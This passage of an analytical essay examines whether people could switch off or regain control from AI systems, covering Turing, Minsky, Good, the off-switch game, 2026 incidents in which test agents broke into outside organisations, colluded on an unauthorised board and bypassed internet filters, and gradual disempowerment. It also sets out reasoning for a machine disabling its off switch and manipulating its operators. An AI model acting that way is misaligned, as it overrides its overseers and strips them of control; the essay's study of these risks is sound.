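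Language models have made part of this much easier. A modern model was trained on a great deal of text about what people value, and if someone asked it to plan an economy, it would probably mention drinking water without being prompted. Ulric Neisser, a psychologist whom Burck quotes, said in 1964 that a human decision-maker is supposed to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, while a computer can deal only with what its programmer anticipated. That limit no longer applies to computers in general. But a model that can describe what people value can still act against it if its training has rewarded something else strongly enough.

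### Agents that left their test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to attack computer systems when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

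This is probably the closest real event to Wiener's victory on points. METR's finding doesn't suggest that the agents bore Hugging Face any ill will. They were seeking information about a score, and the company's security was an obstacle. The behaviour also fits Samuel's description, since finding out how the scorer works is a subsidiary aim for an agent whose objective is a high score. However, METR had to infer the motive, and a model's written reasoning does not always reliably show why it acted.

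The dates support Wiener's point about speed. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Its engineers could have stopped the agents at any time if they had known.

OpenAI later found a similar fault in a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). British government tests had found the same problem in an early version of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. With some of its safeguards switched off, that model completed unrequested attacks on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs,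 as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, so the more capable model went outside its task more than four times as often, even though it may have better understood where the task ended.

Other evidence is more reassuring. In about 71 per cent of runs, the early GPT-6 Astra did not complete such an attack, even with safeguards off. OpenAI's own tests caught the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra while the company could still withhold the model. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic estimated a very low but not negligible risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on aims of its own. That estimate concerns an older model, and Anthropic was judging its own product. It is also compatible with the incidents of 2026, because a model can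 break out of a test and still be far from able to cause a catastrophe.

Developers may also be able to train some of this behaviour away, but perhaps not for long, since the deception missing from Claude Opus 4.8 in the vending test returned in the next model. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks after its models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Those steps reduced the opportunities for harm while engineers worked on the cause, but they do not by themselves show that the engineers fixed it.

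The break-ins happened during tests of how well agents could attack computers. Agents in such tests have tools and habits that an economic planner would not need, so the break-ins are a poor guide to how an AI system would behave while setting grain quotas. They do answer Darrach's critics on one point, since the software got past limits its makers intended, without malice and without first rewriting its own ethics. But they do not show how often a planner would do this, or whether it would do serious harm.

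A planner would also run for much longer than a test. Suppose it had an independent 1 per cent chance each month of seriously overstepping its authority. The chance that it would do so at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 per cent. A month-long test would most likely reveal no problem.

A short test can show little about whether a machine would try to stay in charge, because an agent whose objective is a high score on that test gains little from still running a year later. But a planner meant to keep producing output every year can increase next year's output only if people leave it running, so it could also come to aim at avoiding interruption.

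## Why switching the machine off might not work

A planner that aimed to avoid interruption would still need electricity, which people could cut off. Darrach asks in *Life*, "Why not just unplug the thing if it got out of hand?" There is no reason not to for almost every existing machine, but unplugging works only if somebody can reach the switch and people can cope with the consequences.

Turing (1951) raised the idea of switching off a thinking machine in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on the BBC's Third Programme. He said that such a machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people could keep machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would as a species "feel greatly humbled". He never claims that turning off the power would work, only that people would feel humbled even if it did. The remark is closer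 to an aside than to a proposal for controlling machines, which is how later writers often treat it.

Turing also held in *Can Digital Computers Think?* that people can give a machine orders without knowing what will come of them, just as someone can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates. People who do not know what a machine is about to do will have trouble recognising the strategic moment to switch it off.

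In another talk that year, the one in which he expected machines to take control, Turing mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose people have destroyed most of their machines out of fear. Butler had recommended destroying machines, seriously or half seriously, in an 1863 article that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, calling for "war to the death" against every one of them. Butler added that if anyone thought this impossible, that proved people were already the machines' servants. Minsky makes a more careful version of this argument when he writes about dependence.

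### Minsky's answers and Good's

Minsky gave Darrach two reasons why switching the machine off might not work. He famously compared it to cutting off a country's food supply. He also cited the Cold War, saying that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI and that "With our system switched off, they would have us at their mercy." The remark about surviving at the computers' sufferance appears a few lines later, so people in Darrach's article end up choosing between being at the mercy of the computers and being at the mercy of the Russians.

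People might leave the machine running because they need it to supply food or because they fear losing a war to the Russians without it. In either case, the machine wouldn't have to defend itself. The food supply would be at risk from the first hour of an outage until something else took over the work. The Russians would be a threat only if they noticed the gap and could exploit it, but the effects of losing a war might be permanent.

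How much the Russians could have done depends on how much of the American defence the machine ran. American submarines in 1970 could retaliate without any AI system, so switching one off would not have disarmed the country. Minsky was imagining a later time, when switching it off would. He also seems to assume that the Russian machine would go on obeying the Russians. If they were three years behind, they might face the same problem three years later. Both countries would then be better off if they switched their machines off together, but, as in the payoff table, each would be afraid to go first.

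In his answer, published the same year, Good argues that the machine could recommend its own operators. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints the passage, in which the machine suggests paying them well and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concludes that people must watch the machine's "motivation", just as they should watch that of politicians.

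In the early steps, a well-paid operator has a reason not to switch off the machine that pays him, and an operator about to retire has little reason to object to the robot that will replace him. The machine doesn't disobey anyone before the robots arrive. An institution could prevent this by choosing the operators without the machine's input, but institutions don't reliably do such things well. Large companies, for example, still choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, despite decades of complaints.

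The last step in Good's argument is much weaker. Prisons need police and judges who follow orders, and he does not explain why they would follow orders from a machine. He has moved from a machine that gives advice to a government that obeys it, and the hard part of a takeover is getting from one to the other.

### A rule for switching off

Minsky's answers name two costs, and together they amount to a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the machine will do serious harm if it keeps running, and *D* the damage it would do. Let *C* be the cost of the outage and *R* what the country would lose to its rivals while the machine is off. People should switch it off only if

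*pD* > *C* + *R*,

or, dividing by *D*, only if *p* is greater than (*C* + *R*)/*D*. That fraction is the threshold, the probability of harm at which switching off becomes worth the cost.

The invented figures below, in billions of dollars, are for a country that puts a machine in charge of more of its economy every few years.

| What the machine does | Outage (*C*) | Loss to rivals (*R*) | Damage (*D*) | Threshold for *p* |
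|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises planners | 5 | 5 | 500 | 2% |
| Runs ports and freight | 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Runs most of the economy | 700 | 200 | 1,500 | 60% |
| Runs it, and nobody else can | 1,800 | 300 | 2,000 | 105% |

While the machine only gives advice, a 1 in 50 chance of harm is enough to justify switching it off. By the last row, the chance would have to be 105 per cent, so even certain harm would not justify switching it off.

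The damage from switching the machine off can grow faster than the share of work it does. That damage is roughly the loss per day multiplied by the number of days it takes people to get something else working. Delegating more raises the daily loss and also lengthens the outage, because the people who used to do the work retire or forget how. If the daily loss and the length of the outage both go up tenfold, the total damage goes up a hundredfold.

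Evidence of danger may build up over the same years but never catch up with the rising threshold. Suppose officials put *p* at 1 per cent while the machine advises, 10 per cent when it runs freight, 40 per cent when it runs most of the economy, and finally 100 per cent. Each figure is below the threshold for its row, so officials who follow the rule leave the machine on at every stage and can defend the decision with correct arithmetic.

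The officials wrongly assume that they can make each decision again later at the same cost. The cost of switching off rises from 150 in the second row to 900 in the third. If officials in the second row expected this, they would have to count losing the lower-cost option as one of the harms of continuing, and that might well lead them to switch the machine off.

A country could also keep its threshold low. If a simpler standby system cut the outage in the third row from 700 to 200, the threshold would fall from 60 per cent to about 27. An agreement that rivals would switch off too would remove *R* and lower the threshold from 60 per cent to 47. Both measures look wasteful in years when the machine works well. Standby systems cost money, and a finance minister will question the expense after a decade without a failure.

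The result changes if the machine could kill everyone. Suppose that damage were a thousand times as great as the outage and the loss to rivals combined. Switching the machine off would then be justified if *p*, the chance of disaster, were above 0.1 per cent, so people should be willing to accept a ruinous outage to avoid a very small risk. In practice, people would disagree about *p*. One expert would put it at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, and nobody could prove either of them wrong, whereas the outage would be certain if the machine were switched off.

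### What two outages cost

No country has switched off a machine that ran its economy, so the nearest evidence comes from computers that stopped by accident. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose software protects business computers from attack, sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines around the world, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024).

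The losses were large but far short of famine. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) puts the direct cost to the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. Manufacturers lost about $6 million each on average and airlines $143 million. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage disrupted a quarter of the 500, including every airline among them. According to Neowin, Parametrix's chief executive told Reuters that the worldwide cost might reach $15 billion. Parametrix insures companies against this sort of failure, so it had some interest in publicising the cost.

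CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and people had to repair many of them one at a time. More than 97 per cent of the Windows computers running the software were back online by 24 July, five days after the crash, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*. Industries that relied on physical computers took longer to recover than those using the cloud, as Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* notes.

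The American economy produces roughly $80 billion a day, so the $5.4 billion loss was about a fifteenth of one day's output. That counts only slightly against Darrach's claim that disconnecting a society's computers would threaten complete breakdown, because the failure affected less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows machines. Multiplying the loss by a hundred would not give the cost of losing all of them, because people can use other computers when only a few fail. Nobody knows how many would have to fail before that became impossible. The failed software also made no business decisions, and staff still knew how to run an airline. Some wrote out boarding passes by hand.

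On 20 October 2025 Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to a large part of the internet, had problems for about 15 hours in its busiest region, northern Virginia. Banking apps, games and messaging services stopped working in several countries. According to Amazon, two copies of a program that maintains internet addresses fell out of sync and left a major database without an address. The automatic system could not repair this, so engineers did it by hand. The database was reachable again within three hours, but full recovery took most of the day, partly because so many systems were trying to restart at once.

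In both cases people removed the cause fairly quickly and then spent far longer recovering. A deliberate switch-off could go better than this, because engineers could choose the day and shut things down in stages. It could also go worse, because people who no longer trusted the machine would have to run the economy with something else instead of restoring the old system, as they do after an accident. The five-second trading halt of 2010 caused little disruption partly because the same programs could start again when it ended.

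### The pauses of 2026

AI companies deliberately stopped some of their own work in 2026. After OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some work for several weeks after its own models' break-ins.

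OpenAI stopped again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The company ended that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), instead linked the pause to earlier incidents and reported that OpenAI would resume once it was confident of additional safeguards.

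The cost is hard to estimate. The August pause was in training, and customers could still use the existing models, so OpenAI mainly lost time and whatever its idle computers cost. For comparison, losing all its revenue for two weeks would have cost about $1.5 billion, based on an August report in The Business Times that revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. Lost time matters when rivals keep going, and Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, two days after the September incident. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much business that release took from it.

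Anthropic's policy on pausing development is a commercial version of Minsky's argument about the Russians. The company had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). It nevertheless stopped part of its work in August.

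The pauses are good evidence that people in charge of the most advanced systems can still stop them, and will fall somewhat behind competitors to do so. They belong near the top of the table, where *C* is small, because delaying a training run at OpenAI did not cut off any city's water. The pauses also came after the July attack, since OpenAI did not know during the attack that the agents were its own.

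### Whether a machine would leave its switch alone

So far the machine has done nothing to protect itself. Some researchers saw no reason why it should, unless its makers had given it an instinct for self-preservation. But Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that most goals give a machine the same reason to avoid interruption as the planner had. Stuart Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

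*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), by Russell and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, models the dispute as a game between a robot and its human supervisor. The robot has thought of an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing its supervisor, perhaps by disabling the off switch. It can announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The robot is designed to seek whatever is good for her, but it can only estimate what that is. She cannot write out everything she wants, though in the simplest version of the game she always recognises a bad plan.

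Suppose the robot is an economic planner that proposes to replace a country's forty grain stores with four. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the plan will benefit people by 10 units and a 30 per cent chance that it will harm them by 15 units.

| What the planner does | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 10 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Announces the plan and waits | 10 | 0 | 7 |
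| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best because the supervisor stops the plan in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Let *G* be the average gain from the good cases (0.7 × 10 = 7) and *L* the average loss from the bad ones (0.3 × 15 = 4.5). Acting at once is worth *G* − *L*, and waiting is worth *G*. Since neither *G* nor *L* can be negative,

*G* ≥ max(*G* − *L*, 0).

If the machine assigns some probability to both outcomes, waiting is strictly better than either alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as an example of the known result that free information never hurts someone who can use it. From the supervisor's decision whether to switch it off, the machine learns something about its plan that it could not work out alone. It would learn nothing from a lightning strike that cut the power, so it would have no reason to accept that kind of shutdown.

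If a machine is certain its plan is good, *L* is zero, and waiting is worth no more than acting. If the supervisor might stop a good plan by mistake, waiting is worth less, so the machine does better by disabling the switch. People would sometimes want this. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But a machine could also treat adults like the toddler and deny them control of the switch.

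How many mistakes it will put up with depends on its confidence. Suppose the supervisor decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*, and for a plan that looks good on balance this beats acting at once only if

*e* < *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If the planner is 70 per cent confident, it will still wait for her even if she is wrong up to 39 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent confidence, it will wait only if she is wrong no more than about 1.5 per cent of the time, so it would not wait for the loan officer who misjudged 5 loans in 100. The paper itself uses a more realistic pattern of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any machine beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on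 only five statistics.

The danger comes from a machine that is confident and wrong, since people lose little if the machine goes ahead when its confidence is justified. The planner that counted only output is an extreme case, because its objective leaves out what people want, so it has nothing to be unsure of.

Making machines as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. A national economy offers an enormous number of actions. The owner of such a machine would also have to compete with owners of more decisive ones.

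The game's inventors acknowledge its limits. The machine moves once, and it can learn what people want only by watching whether they press the switch. If it had another source of that information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

The game also assumes that switching off does no harm, a limit that matters more for Minsky's scenario. Suppose instead that people lose 5 when the machine is switched off. The supervisor still stops the bad grain plan, since losing 5 is better than losing 15, but the planner's gain from waiting falls from 4.5 to 3. If switching off would make people lose more than 15, she lets even the bad plan through. Waiting then gives the planner no information, and a small chance that she presses the switch by mistake is enough to make bypassing her the better choice. Dependence therefore weakens the machine's reason to defer to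 people as well as their willingness to overrule it. Vetoing a single plan would do much less harm than switching off the whole system, which is a good reason to build in a veto.

Nobody knows how to reliably build a machine that serves its supervisor, so how such a machine would behave is a matter of theory. In experiments since 2025, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, usually while trying to finish a task. How often they do this varies greatly with the wording of their instructions.

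### The case that an off switch is easy

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks switching a machine off is much easier than people have made it sound. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014) reviews a book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a machine far cleverer than people could dominate the world. Davis wrote that a switch the machine cannot block is "very easily done, since we are building them". The makers would put a device inside the robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal.

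Ernie Davis doubts that intelligence brings so much power. In *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he says that if someone put a genius from 2019 into a Neolithic village, the villagers could kill him however much he knew. He calls Stuart Russell's idea of keeping machines unsure about human goals "too clever by half", and would prefer that engineers plan for failures as they do with everything else. He gave autonomous AI less than a 1 in 100 chance of becoming one of humanity's major problems in the next two hundred years.

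Davis is probably right about robots. A machine with one body and one power supply can have a hidden switch, and Omohundro's argument implies that the machine would have a reason to disable it, not that it would be able to. Software is harder to switch off because an AI system may run as thousands of copies in several data centres, alongside other people's work. Operators can still cut the power, but they have to know where all the copies are. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program that spreads through other people's computers learns to fake its own death.

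The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that works on the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The reply is mostly about power, and its only point about shutdown buttons is that they would not work unless the machine accepts correction and continues to accept it after modifying itself. It argues that a machine thinking a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years' worth of thinking in an hour. That would not remove a grenade from a robot's chest, but it might be long enough for the machine to find the right thing to say to whoever holds the trigger, which is Good's point about operators.

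Davis's estimate also depended partly on his belief that AI was far from human ability. In 2019 he said he would be impressed by a program that could read a simple story and answer questions about it, and that startling progress in understanding would change his timeline and make the problem harder. Language models now answer such questions routinely. He said it would also change his view if AI systems turned out to be inherently prone to pursuing their own purposes. The break-ins of 2026 are close to that but not quite the same, since the agents seem to have been after a test score.

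His most important concession applies however clever the machine is. He told AI Impacts that if a system controls the power grid, and the grid won't work without it, "then you're in trouble". In 2014 he had wanted the grid and nuclear weapons left to conventional programs that people understand very well. Minsky and Papert gave much the same advice in *Life*, so the two sides agree about what people should do but disagree about whether they will do it. Even an engineer who can build a perfect off switch has no say in how much a government later connects to the machine.

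People can switch off a newly installed computer and go on living as they did before. If it had run their irrigation for thirty years and nobody else knew how the system worked, they could still switch it off, but they would need another way to water the crops.

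## How people could lose the means to take control back

Farmers who wanted to run their own irrigation again after thirty years of machine control might fail for different reasons. The machine could resist them, for instance by locking the pump house. It could give up control at once, but nobody alive might know how to set the valves. Or a distant company could own the system and ignore the farmers, because they no longer work for it or buy anything from it, and no official needs their votes.

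People may be unable to take control back even if the machine doesn't resist. Farmers may have forgotten how the irrigation valves work, or they may lack *leverage* over the company. Leverage is what people can withhold (labour, taxes, military service, consent) to make those in power heed them. The line in *Life* that people "might never get it back" applies whether the obstacle is resistance, lost skill or lack of leverage, but each needs a different remedy. A better off switch could help against a machine that resists, but it would not teach farmers how to irrigate, and an irrigation manual would not give them leverage over the company.

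Saying that people will never regain control is a much stronger claim than saying they won't regain it soon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. They might still be numerous and prosperous. Nations have often lost their influence but kept the means to restore it. Poland disappeared from the map in 1795 and returned in 1918, after the empires that had divided it collapsed.

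### Butler, Weizenbaum and Kaczynski

Butler devotes three chapters of *Erewhon* to a fictional professor's treatise that persuaded the country to give up its machines. The professor writes that people would be "extinct in six weeks" if they lost every tool and scrap of clothing along with the knowledge of how to make more. He thinks machines come to rule people by serving them. Each improvement is worth having, so people make it, and they end up spending their lives tending machines. He therefore wants to destroy as many machines as people can do without, before people come to depend on those too.

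The people in *Erewhon* take back control by destroying everything invented in the previous 271 years, and a civil war halves the population. The novel is a satire, so its numbers are not estimates. Its professor predicts extinction within six weeks, but only for people who lose everything at once, down to their knives. The Erewhonians survive because they keep their older tools and know how to use them. How badly a society would suffer without its newest machines depends largely on whether it still has what those machines replaced.

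Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that institutions had come to rely on programs nobody understood any longer, so nobody could know the rules behind their decisions. Changing those rules was also unsafe, because a substantial change would probably break the whole system, perhaps beyond repair. He concluded that such systems "can therefore only grow".

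The approach of the year 2000 tested whether people could change programs they only partly understood. Many old programs stored years as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Programmers, some of them called back from retirement, worked through code that other people had written decades earlier. Estimates usually put the worldwide cost at $300 billion or more. Few serious failures followed, but the work took years, a fixed deadline and colleagues who still knew the old languages. Programmers also mostly corrected the dates and left the rest of the code alone. Weizenbaum overstated how hard it is to change such systems, but he was right that nobody may know the rules they follow, and this is truer of neural networks than of any system he had seen.

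Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. In September 1995 the *Washington Post* printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, after he offered to stop the killings in return. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted a passage from it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read the passage there before he knew who had written it. He reprinted it in his April 2000 *Wired* article, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. One of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

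Kaczynski thought people might "drift into a position of such dependence" on machines that they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. He did not suggest that people would deliberately give machines power or that machines would seize it. People would let machines make more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions that kept society running were too complex for people to make. Turning the machines off would then "amount to suicide". If people did keep control, he added, it would probably be held by a tiny elite that no longer needed anyone else's work.

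Kaczynski was a murderer, but that doesn't make the argument worse, and it wasn't really his, since nearly every step appears in Butler, Good and *Life*. It is harder to dismiss than Darrach's version because it doesn't assume that machines have a faulty objective or resist people. Its weakest step is the claim about complexity. Engineers cannot calculate the flows in a power grid by hand, but they can tell whether the lights are on, and they decide whom the grid serves. People would lose control only if they could no longer judge the results either, and Kaczynski gives no reason to expect that. He also doesn't explain why nobody would keep a simpler system in reserve. His remedy, destroying industrial society, would itself cause the catastrophe he describes, because billions of people already depended on industry for food.

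### What happens to skills that people stop using

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it came into routine use with those done without it in the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after, a drop of about a fifth in the detection rate.

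Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The Hospitalist reports that the drop was larger at centres that started with higher rates, which the researchers took to mean that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Chance alone would produce the same pattern, because a centre whose rate was unusually high by luck in one three-month period will tend to do worse in the next. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* quotes Budzyń and colleagues as concluding only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection.

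*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of patients before they had the software and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they used the software. After it was removed, they showed no clear lasting benefit or harm once the researchers had allowed for differences between patients.

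The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was gone were 0.93 times the odds before, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The bottom of that range would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. In Poland the figure was 0.69, with a margin from 0.53 to 0.89. A true value of 0.8 would fit both studies. The software had also not helped the experienced Norwegians while they had it, so they had little reason to rely on it. AI can also help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six doctors, reports that those who had trained with such software did better work later.

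*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which skill and delegation affect each other, and past a certain threshold the loss of skill becomes self-reinforcing and irreversible. Nobody has measured such a threshold, and the paper calls for randomised trials to estimate the rates in its model. To estimate the speed of loss, it assumes that people lose a constant proportion of their skill in each period. Applied to the Polish figures, that assumption implies that the doctors would lose 61 per cent of their unaided detections within a year and find adenomas in only 11 patients in 100, but the Norwegian data show no comparable loss.

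A profession can lose a skill even if none of its members forget it. The Polish and Norwegian doctors had all learned to do colonoscopies without AI. If a profession stopped teaching the unaided skill, and its members were spread evenly over careers of 40 years, half the people who had it would retire within 20 years and the rest within 40. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes firms moving towards an arrangement in which people set the aims, machines do the work, and a shrinking group of people vouches for the results. In its account, the traditional apprenticeships that would train that group's successors collapse. As a remedy, it suggests using AI to give learners simulated practice.

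People can sometimes relearn what they have lost. The United States made a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, until the 1980s. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had left. Engineers eventually made it again, late and at an extra cost of about $69 million. The delay was tolerable because the existing warheads still worked and the rest of the economy was running normally. A country that had forgotten how to distribute food without its machines would have only days to relearn it, as the effects of an outage suggest.

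### When institutions stop needing people

Skill gives people little influence over institutions that can do without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence permanently even if AI improved only in small steps and no machine tried to seize power. They call this *gradual disempowerment*. They say economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests today for two reasons. The first is that people control these systems openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems cannot function without people's work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to take part.

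Firms bake bread for ordinary people because those people earn wages to spend on it. If machines do the work more cheaply, wages fall, and firms produce for whoever still has money, including governments and other firms. Consumers can still choose what to buy, but their choices determine less of what the economy makes.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991 Soviet hard-liners sent troops against the Russian parliament in Moscow, but commanders refused to storm the building, and the coup collapsed in three days. A machine soldier would refuse such an order only if somebody had designed it to. Competing states also have a reason to replace human officials with faster machines, just as competing firms have a reason to replace workers.

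Culture has depended on people because, until now, ideas could spread only through them. A belief that left its followers unable to work or raise children tended to disappear with them. AI systems can produce songs, news and sermons regardless of what happens to the audience. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people working alone will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams' work expresses values that people working alone would not have expressed, but wins because it is cheaper, culture may move away from what people want even though people still sign all of the work.

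Losses in one of these systems spread to the others. A worker who loses her wages depends on state benefits, but the state no longer collects tax on those wages and has less reason to keep her content. Machine-written news may persuade voters that it is sensible to hand over more decisions, and they may vote to repeal the rules that protected their incomes. Companies that have grown rich on AI can pay for more of that news and lobby for weaker rules.

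People can lose leverage over the state even as their country gets richer. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 60 is wages, and the state takes 30 per cent of all income. If every worker goes on strike, the state loses 18, or 60 per cent of its revenue. In practice it would lose more, because workers also run the machines. Now suppose AI triples the country's income to 300 while wages fall to 15. The state collects 90, of which only 4.5 comes from wages, so a general strike costs it 5 per cent of its revenue. It could pay people the 45 they lost in wages and still have 45 left, more than its entire revenue before. Nobody would need to be poorer, but people would depend on the state's decision to pay them most of their income, and a strike would no longer be enough to change what the state decides.

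### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from oil or mineral rents rather than from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them *rentier states*. Their rulers can pay the police and army without taxing people much, so taxpayers have less to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a partial preview of a state funded by AI.

The evidence that oil weakens democracy is disputed. In a 2001 study, the American political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Some of the correlation may exist because countries with weak governments never developed much else to export.

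Rulers who do not need their people treat them very differently from one country to another. Citizens of Kuwait and Qatar get free health care and well-paid public jobs. Oil made the average income in Equatorial Guinea high by African standards, but most people stayed poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. It has remained one and has saved much of the money in a public fund.

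Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, which is a reason for hope because several of the countries likely to automate first are also old democracies. But Norway still needed its people to work and pay taxes. Every oil state has needed people to drill wells and guard its rulers, and any of those workers or guards could refuse. A state that got its income from AI might not need even the guards, so people could probably lose more leverage than they have in oil states.

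### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) calls the paper one of the smarter arguments of its kind but rejects it. The post questions whether humans were ever in control. It sees no reason to expect AIs to collude against people, since Chinese and American AIs are unlikely to collude even with each other, and it expects "checks and balances forever" instead. It adds that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, yet societies hardly ever unite against harmless individuals.

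However, gradual disempowerment does not require collusion, just as bakers do not have to conspire to stop baking for people without money. The lone individual is also safe partly because millions of similar people rely on the same laws and can defend them. In this scenario, they would all lose their leverage together. The doubt about whether humans were ever in control is harder to answer. Calvin makes much the same point to Byerley in Asimov's story. Nobody steered the industrial revolution, and many who lived through it had no vote. But factory owners needed workers, and the workers eventually used that to get shorter hours and the vote.

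*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the fullest critique, argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on *misaligned* AI, which pursues aims its owners do not share, or end with a few people in charge instead of none. If machines own nothing, the income they produce goes to their owners. The leaders of two or three countries and a handful of AI companies are few enough to strike a bargain, and honest AI advisers could warn them in time. The writer guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is ten times as likely as a future in which AI does what its owners want but all humans still lose power.

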